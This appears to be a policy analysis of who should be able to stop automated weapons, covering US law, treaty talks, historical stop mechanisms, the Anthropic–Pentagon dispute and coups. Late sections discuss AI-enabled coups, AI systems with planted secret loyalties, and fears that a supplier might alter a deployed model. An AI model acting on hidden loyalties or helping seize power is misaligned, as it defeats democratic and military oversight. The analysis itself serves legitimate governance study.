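According to Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote in a January AI strategy memo that the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". This may be a sign of the direction the Pentagon will take.

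A week after the president's order, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Hegseth to object. Gallego (2026) says the existing directive ensures that weapons work as intended, stay within set areas, "allow for termination" and withstand manipulation. He warns that a hurried rewrite could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He also argues that if an American weapon killed civilians in a host country, that country might withdraw the right to use its airfields or airspace, which gives an enemy a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into doing so.

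The letter contained six questions for Hegseth, with answers due by 26 June. They cover friendly fire, manipulation by adversaries, briefings for allies and the staff assigned to prevent civilian harm. None is about who could halt the weapons if such an attack began, although the danger described in the letter would call for stopping them quickly across a whole theatre.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

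The department that issued a directive can rewrite it, so some members of Congress want to put parts of it into law through the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed detailed requirements on 10 June. Autonomous weapons would have to allow human supervision, include methods for intervention or termination, have fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control, and keep records of how they chose their targets. The bill would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Commanders would have to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

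The committee took substantial parts of its text from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Senate version, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), requires weapons to let commanders or operators end the use of force during a mission, but only "when appropriate given system design", and its whole list of requirements applies only "to the maximum extent practicable". A manufacturer that builds a weapon without an antenna to receive a stop order could argue that the design makes a mid-mission stop inappropriate. If the final law contains the design qualifier, the requirement may therefore be weakest for the weapons that are hardest to stop.

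Kelly's bill also calls for manual control when an enemy is jamming the weapon, again where the design makes this appropriate. This would be hard to achieve with a drone, because jamming cuts the link used to control it. The bill's testing requirements are firmer. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to certify any weapon able to choose and attack targets without human supervision before it entered service, and the weapon would have to be retested after any significant software update. The Senate committee would also give the director's office a large role, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

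The House took a lighter approach. The draft that the House Armed Services Committee (2026) printed in May would give the Pentagon a year to revise the directive, with "realistic and combat-effective requirements" for operators to intervene and override. It would also extend the policy to software that recommends targets or attacks, which closes one of the directive's gaps. During markup the committee added a requirement, found in none of the other American texts, for procedures to identify the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force, as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues. This requirement comes closest to addressing who may order a stop, but it leaves the answer to the Pentagon, which could comply by naming an operator for each weapon.

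Neither the House nor the Senate version is law. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its bill 216–212 on 22 July, eight days after a Senate vote to take up its own bill failed 50–46. No final text appears to have emerged by early December.

### NATO, the United Nations, China and Russia

America's allies have adopted similar language. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI include "governability", under which members should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed, gives the same ability as an example of a suitable safeguard. Neither document is legally binding. Like the American principle, both call for this ability only when a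 system behaves in unintended ways, so they do little for a commander who needs to stop weapons that are working as intended.

Government experts at the United Nations have been negotiating a draft text on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The draft includes limits on targets, duration and area, and mechanisms for a weapon to deactivate or destroy itself. Such a mechanism, like an onboard map of forbidden areas, works without a communications link but cannot respond to information that arrives after launch.

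The ability to stop a weapon is central to China's position. Its 2022 working paper for the expert group distinguishes unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. It lists five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, one of which is that nobody can terminate it once it has started, and says humans must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. This is a stricter test than anything in Directive 3000.09. But the other characteristics include indiscriminate killing and an ability to learn beyond human expectations, and many analysts read the paper as requiring all five before a weapon counts as unacceptable. On that reading, the prohibition would cover almost nothing that an army would want to build.

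In its papers to the group, Russia argues that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It mentions intervention and deactivation as possible means of control, not as a general obligation. Russia also excludes munitions from its definition of lethal autonomous weapons. It could therefore argue that a drone that destroys itself on impact is a munition, and that the kind of drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is not an autonomous weapon.

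In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The convention they met under works by consensus, so any member can block a requirement that weapons can be stopped after launch.

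## Why more people may stop a force than may start it

Neither the treaties nor Pentagon policy specifies who may stop an automated force, so an army has to decide how many people should hold that power. In many dangerous activities, few people may start operations, many may stop them, and a stop lasts until someone deliberately ends it. The usual reason is that an unnecessary stop wastes a little time, while a missed one can kill. This is often true in war, but sometimes an unnecessary stop is deadlier than a missed one.

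### Ranges, railways and machines

On American military firing ranges, anyone who sees something unsafe may call a cease fire, and every shooter must obey at once, whatever the caller's rank. Firing resumes only when the officer in charge allows it. A mistaken call delays the unit by a few minutes. Artillery crews have a similar order, "check firing", which anyone present may give in an emergency.

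Railways long ago gave many of their staff the power to stop a train. Perez describes the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, which required drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen to carry detonators, small charges that explode under a train's wheels as a warning. A driver who heard one had to stop, and could then go on only cautiously. If no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

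Railways trust passengers less. On current British trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely. One operator recorded 219 malicious uses of the alarm in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each.

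Machine safety has the clearest rule about restarting. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, a single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which overrides the machine's other functions and lasts until someone resets the device by hand. Resetting must not restart the machine; it only permits a restart, which somebody has to order separately. This way, a worker who releases the button on a press doesn't set it moving while a colleague's arm is still inside.

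A Patriot air defence battery lacked this separation in Iraq in 2003. In March, a Patriot had shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. By most accounts, commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. On 2 April, one battery detected what looked like a ballistic missile, and its headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". The officers apparently meant only to prepare to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired at once. It shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

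### Hold fire, cease fire and cease engagement

American air defence doctrine has three orders for stopping, which differ mainly in what happens to a missile already in the air.

| Order | What the unit does | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Cease engagement | Stops the firing sequence against one target, often to switch to a more urgent one; may keep tracking it | Continue to the target |
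| Cease fire | Does not fire on the target but keeps tracking it, for instance because a friendly fighter is about to attack it | Continue to the target |
| Hold fire | Stops firing, as an emergency measure | Must be prevented from hitting the target, if technically possible |

Only "hold fire" includes an order to abort the shot already under way, so it is stronger than holding fire in the ordinary sense. An officer who recognises a friendly aircraft and shouts "cease fire" has given the wrong order, because a missile already in flight will continue towards the aircraft. A human crew might guess what he meant and destroy the missile, but an automated battery will carry out whatever action its designers assigned to those words. The American services' list of standard radio words, *Multiservice Brevity Codes*, adds "abort", a call to cease an "action/attack/event/mission", which is broad enough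 to cover any of the three.

Air defenders also have standing levels of restraint. Under "weapons free", a unit may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. In long-standing US Army practice, a subordinate commander may impose a stricter level on his own units but may not relax the one his superiors set. The firing range has the same asymmetry, but here it applies to a whole unit for hours or days.

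### The Minuteman inhibit command

The Minuteman, America's land-based nuclear missile, shows how far designers will take the rule when a false stop could also be disastrous. A squadron has 50 missiles and five underground launch centres, each with a crew of two officers. Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, an article for the US Air Force, explains that a launch needs votes from two separate crews. Both officers in a crew must act together to cast its vote. At the launch centre the National Park Service describes, the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both, and the second vote had to come from another centre or an airborne command post.

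University of Arkansas Press' *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (2016) describes a centre of about 1968 where stopping a launch was physically much easier than starting one. The launch key was in a container that opened only with both officers' combinations. The inhibit switch was on the same panel, under a plastic cover that crews normally left open so that they could reach it instantly, which was "a safety requirement".

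But the inhibit command could not always stop a launch. The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961), a declassified study of the missile's safety, describes the original design. If one centre voted to launch, the missiles would go after six hours even without a second vote, so that they could still be used if the other four centres had been destroyed. Another centre could put the missiles on hold by sending an inhibit command, but a launch vote from a second centre would then start the countdown anyway. The designers wanted this so that an enemy agent in one centre could not keep 50 missiles on the ground with the inhibit switch.

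The committee found a serious flaw in the design. An inhibit command stopped the countdown after a launch vote but did not cancel the vote. The missiles therefore stayed one vote away from launch until someone had visited every silo, and some of the centres might not have known this. Crews would also be most nervous at this point, and the committee expected them to be "quite trigger happy". It recommended that the missiles return to normal automatically after a short delay, and that the logic prevent any single officer from blocking a launch permanently.

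In the current Minuteman III system, according to Wiese, several launch centres can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch. One crew can therefore delay a launch but not veto it. This limited power may be the most useful feature for an army to copy for its drones.

### Any one of five, or two of five

Suppose five people can each stop a force, and they act independently. Each has a 1 per cent chance per year of stopping it wrongly, and a 20 per cent chance of failing to act in a real emergency.

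If any one of them may stop the force, a year passes without a false stop only if all five avoid making one. The chance of at least one false stop is therefore

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 per cent a year.

The force misses a necessary stop only if all five fail to act, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent.

If two must agree, a false stop requires at least two wrong votes:

1 − 0.99⁵ − (5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent a year.

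A missed stop now happens whenever fewer than two people act:

0.2⁵ + (5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴) ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 per cent of emergencies.

Letting any one person stop the force and requiring two votes both catch far more emergencies than relying on a single commander, who would miss one in five. Compared with letting any one person stop the force, requiring two votes makes false stops about 50 times rarer and missed stops about 21 times more common. Which rule is better depends on how harmful each error is and how often emergencies arise. If there is one emergency a year, letting any one person stop the force does less expected harm as long as a missed stop is more than about 7.5 times as harmful as a false one. If there is one every ten years, a missed stop must be more than 75 times as harmful. For a force on a quiet patrol near a town, a missed stop would easily exceed that threshold.

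The calculation for two votes assumes that a wrong vote in January still counts in December. If votes lapse after a day, two wrong votes cause a false stop only if they fall within a day of each other, and the chance of that drops to roughly one in 180,000 a year. The early Minuteman design was flawed because the first launch vote stayed valid after the occasion for it had passed.

### Five people with the same bad information

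People who hold the power to stop a force rarely act independently of one another. They may have had the same training, watch the same screens and hear the same rumours. The U.S. Air Force committee warned in 1961 that calculations like the one above should not assume that people in similar environments act independently. It had no systematic data but noted that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers tend to come in spurts.

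Suppose instead that in 10 per cent of emergencies a shared fault, such as an out-of-date map, prevents all five people from seeing the danger, and that in 0.5 per cent of years a shared scare leads all five to stop the force wrongly. Their other errors remain independent, and each person still misses 20 per cent of emergencies overall and wrongly stops the force in 1 per cent of years.

| Who may stop the force | False stops a year, independent | False stops a year, shared scare | Missed stops, independent | Missed stops, shared fault |
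|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person only | 1% | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of five | 4.9% | 3.0% | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| Any two of five | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 10.1% |

When the people who can order a stop share a source of error, such as the same faulty map, missed stops under the any-one rule become about 300 times more common. Giving the power to another fifty people with that map would not help. Requiring two votes also protects less well against false stops, because the same false alarm can prompt the second vote as easily as the first.

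The remedy is to choose people who see different things, such as an infantryman near the target, an officer watching video from another aircraft, and somebody at headquarters who knows about truces and hospitals. An officer watching Rocket Lab's own receivers would have seen no reason to end the first Electron flight, but could not have prevented the mistake if any one officer had the power to end it.

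People can also influence each other directly. The 1961 committee recommended a simple wall between the two officers in a launch centre, so that neither could coerce the other during a launch. And when everyone shares a power, each person may leave it to somebody else to use, as probably happened at the escalator near Boston.

### When stopping does more harm

The case for letting many people stop a force depends on a mistaken stop being the less harmful error, which isn't always true, even in peacetime. In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic when its lead locomotive caught fire. As Perez recounts, firefighters cut the locomotive's fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. But the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train, and with the engine off, nothing supplied air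 to the air brakes. The train rolled into the town, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. The firefighters had good reason to shut down a burning engine and no way of knowing that the brakes depended on it.

In war, people's lives often depend on a machine continuing to fire. If a battery is defending a city against twelve missiles that arrive ten seconds apart, wrongly stopping it for one minute would let about six through. If that would be nine times as harmful as the error the commander fears, such as shooting down a friendly aircraft, stopping the battery is the better choice only when the chance that it needs stopping is above 90 per cent.

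Covering a retreat is similar. If drones are holding off an enemy column while a battalion withdraws, and somebody stops them for ten minutes, vehicles moving at 30 kilometres an hour can advance five kilometres. The drones might be safe, circling with their weapons off, while the soldiers they were protecting are overrun. The person who stopped them may have been watching a village at the other end of the valley rather than the retreat.

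Deterrence is harder to judge because the harm occurs before anyone fights. The U.S. Air Force committee's engineers wrote of the "unsafety" of an oversafe system. They observed that having no missiles at all would guarantee against an unwanted launch but, in their view, leave the country in its least safe position. The same concern shaped a new safeguard for the Minuteman, in which a steady tone sent by cable from the launch centre would keep each missile disabled. If the cable broke, the missile would become ready to receive launch votes. If a broken cable had instead kept the missiles disabled, one explosion at a launch centre could have disabled ten of them.

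Deterrence is a reason to limit how long one person can stop an automated force, and how much of it, but not to take the power away. An enemy has less to fear from a force that one nervous or corrupted officer can shut down permanently. A pause of a few minutes on a quiet day, however, would hardly encourage an invasion.

None of these cases justifies ignoring every stop order during a battle. The battery defending the city may really be tracking a friendly aircraft among the missiles, in which case the sensible order is to hold fire on that target and keep engaging the rest. If an automated force can only stop entirely or not at all, its commander has to choose between protecting the aircraft and protecting the city.

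### Small stops for many people, large stops for few

An army can keep most of the benefit of letting many people stop a force if it requires more senior authority for larger stops. An infantryman has good evidence about the street in front of him but almost none about the rest of the front, so he might be allowed to stop only the drones within a kilometre of him, for ten minutes. A battalion commander might be allowed to stop all the battalion's drones for an hour, while a stand-down of the whole force would need one of a few senior offices.

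American safety law also puts different limits on different emergency powers. Perez notes that a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the secretary of labor must ask a court to do so. The environmental regulator can issue an emergency order itself when there is no time for a lawsuit, but the order lasts at most sixty days. Broad stops can also do lasting damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court faulted the government for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

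The power to stop the force can also be limited in time. Suppose any one of the five people can stop the force for ten minutes, and a second must agree to extend the stop. A real emergency then gets an immediate response unless all five miss it, which happens 0.03 per cent of the time if their misses are independent. The chance of a false stop each year is still 4.9 per cent, but the chance of a long one is closer to 0.1 per cent. Each extension should also need a different person, or one officer could keep the force stopped indefinitely by pressing the button every ten minutes.

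A stop that lapses conflicts with the principle that a stop should not undo itself. If nobody confirms the infantryman's order because headquarters is busy, the drones resume attacking a street that may still be full of civilians. Designers can reduce this danger by choosing what happens after a stop lapses. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* quotes an account in which Minuteman crews give their missiles what amounts to a "stand-down" order every six hours. If a crew doesn't respond to the prompt within ten minutes, the missiles start listening for a launch command from an aircraft, but they don't launch by themselves. Similarly, a lapsed drone stop could return the decision to a commander and leave the drones holding fire until he makes it.

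Keeping the force halted after a lapse is safer for civilians but worse for a battalion in retreat, so commanders should decide beforehand, based on the mission, what follows a lapse. A stand-down for a truce should never lapse by itself, because the truce could then end when somebody forgot to renew a message.

Anyone who orders a short halt also needs to know that the order has been received. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled an Underground carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked as designed, but the passengers saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Similarly, an infantryman who orders his own side's drones to halt and gets no acknowledgement might start shooting at them.

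Restarting a force should require more than stopping it. At a minimum, an army could copy the machine-safety rule that clearing a stop and ordering a restart are separate acts. For larger stops, a second person should confirm that the cause has gone. Aviation regulators require much more. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second crash and before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban twenty months later, and each aircraft needed specified repairs before it could fly again. An army can impose such a condition on a drone that has attacked the wrong people, but not on a battery that an officer stopped by mistake while missiles were on their way. The battery should be able to resume as soon as two people agree that the stop was an error.

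Even a slow restart would lose the force little time on average. If each false stop kept the force down for half an hour, a 4.9 per cent annual chance of one would mean an average loss of about a minute and a half a year. But that average covers only accidental stops. An enemy who managed to trigger a stop would choose the half hour when it would do the most damage, so an army should base its restart times on the worst half hour it could face.

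## Which offices should hold the power to stop

An infantryman may be able to pause the drones on his street, but a larger stop is needed when a government signs a truce or a president sends drones against his own parliament. Larger stops require an office that would know about such events and could act in time. The choice of office also depends on what it might gain by stopping the force wrongfully and who could overrule it. The speeds in this table are rough estimates for a large modern army.

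| Office | What it can know | How fast it can act | What it could gain by a wrongful stop | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | One target and its surroundings | Seconds | Little, beyond avoiding blame | Any superior |
| Field commander | The battle and the orders behind it | Minutes | Spares his own force, or helps a faction he has joined | Higher commanders |
| Head of government | Truces, diplomacy, reports from every service | Minutes to hours | Leaves rivals undefended | Legislature or court, usually slowly |
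| Legislature | Whether a deployment has legal and public support | Hours to months | Leverage over the government | Courts, voters, sometimes a veto |
| Court | What the parties put before it | Days to months | Little | Higher courts |
| Host ally | Its own territory and people | Minutes for airspace, hours for bases | Bargaining power | Nobody, on its own soil |
| Supplier | Faults in its own product | Seconds if it runs the software, otherwise months | Better contract terms | The government, through contracts and law |
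| Automated monitor | What its sensors and rules cover | Under a second | Nothing, though whoever programmed or deceived it may gain | Whoever its designers allow |

### Operators, commanders and monitors

The massacre at My Lai in Vietnam is a good reason to let operators abort attacks and order short local pauses themselves. On 16 March 1968 Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saw American soldiers killing villagers there. He knew more about what was happening than his superiors did, but as a warrant officer he had no authority over the troops on the ground. He landed between them and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked. His radio reports reached the task force's commander, who ordered a ceasefire, but hundreds of people had already died.

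Field commanders can judge better than operators what a stop would expose, such as a retreating battalion. But their careers depend on the mission, and test ranges keep the launch team away from the termination switch for the same reason. Commanders are also more likely than operators to have a political motive for ordering a stop. Their power to stop should probably cover only their own units, and their superiors should be able to reverse a stop.

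An automated monitor is faster than a human official and is not influenced by career concerns. It can check whether drones have left their permitted area or are firing far more than the plan allowed. However, people who know what triggers it will change their behaviour. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges began to halt trading when a leading index fell by 5 per cent, and to close for the day at 7 per cent. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four trading days, and regulators then dropped it. Many analysts thought traders had rushed to sell before a halt could trap them. An enemy would trigger a military monitor on purpose, perhaps by luring drones towards the edge of their permitted area. A monitor is therefore better suited to aborts and brief pauses than to standing down a force.

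### Heads of government and allies

In June 2019 President Trump called off an air strike on Iran, which had shot down an American drone. By his own account, he did so ten minutes before the strike, after hearing that about 150 people would die. The officers who planned the strike had the same estimate, but the decision whether the loss of a drone justified those deaths was his. Heads of government are also the obvious people to order a stand-down for a truce. They may be asleep or dead when the order is needed, so they need named deputies. Hardly anyone can overrule them quickly, which is a bigger difficulty.

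An ally that hosts the force can usually stop it only by closing its own airspace or bases. In July 2016, part of Turkey's military attempted a coup, and tanker aircraft from Incirlik, an air base Turkey shares with American forces, refuelled the plotters' jets. The Turkish government then closed the airspace around the base and cut off its mains electricity. American strikes on Islamic State from Incirlik stopped for about a day.

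Such a closure can leave drones already in the air with nowhere to land. An ally could have its own code for stopping the drones, but that would give an enemy one more code to steal, and the ally might use it in an unrelated dispute. It would be safer to give the ally a direct line to an officer who must, on request, halt flights over its territory and land the drones safely.

### What stopped the troops in Seoul

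Legislatures are usually slow. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, an American president who sends forces into hostilities without Congress's approval has 60 days to end their involvement, and up to 30 more to withdraw them safely. But in December 2024, South Korea's National Assembly voted to demand an end to martial law less than three hours after the president declared it.

South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. A military decree soon banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly. The constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of all assembly members demands it, so at least 151 of the 300 members had to reach the chamber. Police blocked the gates, and some members climbed the fence. Special forces landed by helicopter shortly before midnight and broke in through windows while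 staff piled furniture in the corridors. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members present voted unanimously to end martial law. Troops soon began to leave, although Yoon did not lift martial law until about 4.30.

The members reached their majority partly because soldiers were slow to act. An officer at the command that controls Seoul's airspace delayed the helicopters for about 40 minutes. Another told reinforcements to wait on the far side of the Han River. Kwak Jong-geun, who headed the special forces, testified that Yoon told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Yoon disputed this, but the troops never did what Kwak described. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

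An automated force would not have hesitated in this way unless somebody had designed a substitute for hesitation. The helicopters landed more than an hour before the vote. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses ten kilometres of city in six minutes, so machines sent at 10.30 to close the chamber could have arrived before most members had left home. The assembly would then have been unable to use its legal power to end martial law.

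Designers could mark the parliament as off-limits on the machines' onboard maps, and require consent from outside the government to change the maps. They could also make any armed deployment at home depend on approval from officers at several levels. That would bring back some of the people who could hesitate, as people did in Seoul, although a president would have a say in choosing them.

The legislature could also have its own stop order. The speaker and a few deputies in different places could each have the power to pause domestic deployments for 12 hours, long enough for members to gather and decide. A vote would be a poor trigger for the pause because members must first be able to meet. In South Korea, the pause would have to exclude air defences and the units facing the North.

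### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon told two courts that it feared a supplier could disable its software during a war. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked in autumn 2025 for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

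At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" his department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the formal designation followed on 3 March.

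In a memorandum explaining the fear behind the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" its model or alter the model's behaviour during an operation. Government lawyers added that the company might alter the model beforehand, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

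Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record connected the second incident with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeal ruling. Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it. The proposed phone call is the better evidence for the government. If the Pentagon had agreed, an Anthropic executive would have had a say in whether certain operations could use Claude. The executive could have withheld permission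 but could not have halted a model already running.

In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) replied that it had no technical means to disable, alter or influence Claude once the model was running on classified systems. It could not see how the Pentagon was using the model and could shape the model's behaviour only before deployment. The government tested each version before using it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and updating it means training a replacement.

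Neither court found that Anthropic had a switch, but the two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had backed away from its claim about a backdoor. She ruled the designation unlawful, finding that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic. In March she had said that if the chain of command was the concern, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026).

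On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a broader law, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority reasoned that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, that Anthropic's training shapes every one, and that the company's good intentions made no difference under this law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deliberate subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its terms. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant one.

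The evidence supports a fear about future versions much better than a fear of a shutdown in mid-battle. But if an army depends on software that runs on its supplier's computers, the supplier can stop that software very quickly, whatever the terms of the contract. According to a report that Perez cites, Anthropic had only 90 minutes when it had to withdraw two of its models in June.

The litigation also suggests how slowly courts would stop a force. Anthropic sued in California on 9 March and won a temporary order 17 days later. It filed an emergency request in Washington on 11 March, and the judges took four weeks to refuse it. They were reluctant to impose "judicial management" on how the Pentagon secures AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A judge would probably be even more reluctant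 to halt drones in battle. Courts are better suited to reviewing a stop that someone else has ordered and deciding whether it may continue.

### NSPM-11 and the independent brake

Trump's memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, had meanwhile set a general rule against supplier control. It requires agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), is broader and covers any entity, "commercial or otherwise", that lacks prior approval. An allied government is neither a company nor an adversary, so the memorandum itself would not prevent an ally from having its own power to stop a system.

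As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year if they inform two of the president's advisers, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress.

The main argument for the rule is that elected governments should decide how to fight, and troops should be able to rely on their equipment. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, objects to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A company sees little of the battle, and a foreign government may have influence over its business. The rule is useful even if the supplier is loyal, because an enemy could bribe or hack its way into any channel the company can use. The same reasoning applies to a supplier's hidden controls and to a satellite service it can cut off.

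Critics can reply that the rule removes a check that the government doesn't control. The supplier often knows most about a product's faults. Suppose a company discovers, a week after delivery, that an update makes drones mistake ambulances for troop carriers. It can warn the Pentagon but cannot halt the drones, and the officials who decide whether to listen are trying to win a war. Suppliers may also become less willing to refuse a use in advance. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a similar designation. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

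The government has the better argument on the narrow question of whether a supplier should hold an off switch. A company that can disable an army is dangerous however good its motives, and voters can't remove its executives. But the government could still use suppliers' knowledge by requiring them to report dangerous faults immediately to an office that can order a pause, and by protecting them from losing contracts for doing so. NSPM-11 neither forbids nor provides for such an arrangement.

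### Coups by the leader and against the leader

A supplier's refusal might matter most if a government turned its machines on its own citizens. *AI-enabled coups*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), argues that a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Military and government leaders could replace soldiers with machines loyal only to them, and would then need no one else's cooperation. The paper also warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties and that a few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems.

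A leader who alone can stop an automated force largely controls it. Once he has sent it against his opponents, nobody else can call it back. He can also stand down the units guarding parliament while the others advance. Giving more people the power to stop the force reduces this danger but creates another, because a general who can stand down the whole force could then take the capital with a few hundred armed followers. Properly built machines would obey his order, whereas human guards might ignore it once they saw what was happening.

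No single rule can fully protect against both plotters who ground the government's drones and a leader who uses them to close the parliament. A machine cannot reliably distinguish defending a government from helping to overthrow one. The government can reduce the problem by keeping human guards at the parliament, the courts and the main broadcasters. Plotters would then gain less by grounding the drones, and a leader would have to persuade some of the guards before he could close the parliament.

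Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would make it harder for one insider to plant a secret loyalty throughout the force. But every supplier's machines would then need a stop that works, and a truce could fail if one supplier's drones did not halt.

The paper can be criticised for concentrating on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development. The danger to a parliament could begin earlier, since machines that obey orders could surround a building without great intelligence. Automated forces would still need people to arm, charge and repair them, and those people could refuse. Their refusal would matter in a long civil war, but a coup may be over before the machines need recharging.

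People also disagree about whether AI should be loyal to the law instead of to a leader. Davidson discusses the downsides in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an AXRP podcast interview. Events in Seoul illustrate one difficulty. Yoon's decree had the form of a lawful order, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule on it, while a law-abiding drone would have had minutes to decide whether to obey. The assembly's vote was a much clearer signal because the constitution specifies what must follow. A machine could act on an authenticated message that the vote had passed.

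### Three possible allocations

The simplest arrangement keeps every stop within the chain of command. Operators and monitors abort single engagements, and field commanders pause their own units. The head of government or the defence minister can stand down the whole force, and only they can order it back into action. Legislatures, courts and allies have to persuade the government, and suppliers can only send warnings. Current American policy comes close to this. This arrangement limits the number of codes an enemy could steal, and nobody outside the armed forces and the government can halt a battle by mistake. But it offers no quick protection against the head of government, and in Seoul it would have left the decision to stop with Yoon.

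A country could use that arrangement abroad and for air defence, but add outside checks on armed deployments at home. The speaker of the legislature or the president of the highest court could pause a domestic deployment for 12 hours without the government's consent. A majority vote could end the pause early or extend it until a further vote, and neither the speaker nor the judge could order a second pause for the same deployment. The country would give up some protection against an armed uprising, because rebels who captured the speaker could ground the government's drones for 12 hours. There would also be more mistaken pauses, because more people could order them. Lawyers would argue about whether a drone that takes off at home and crosses the border counts as a domestic deployment.

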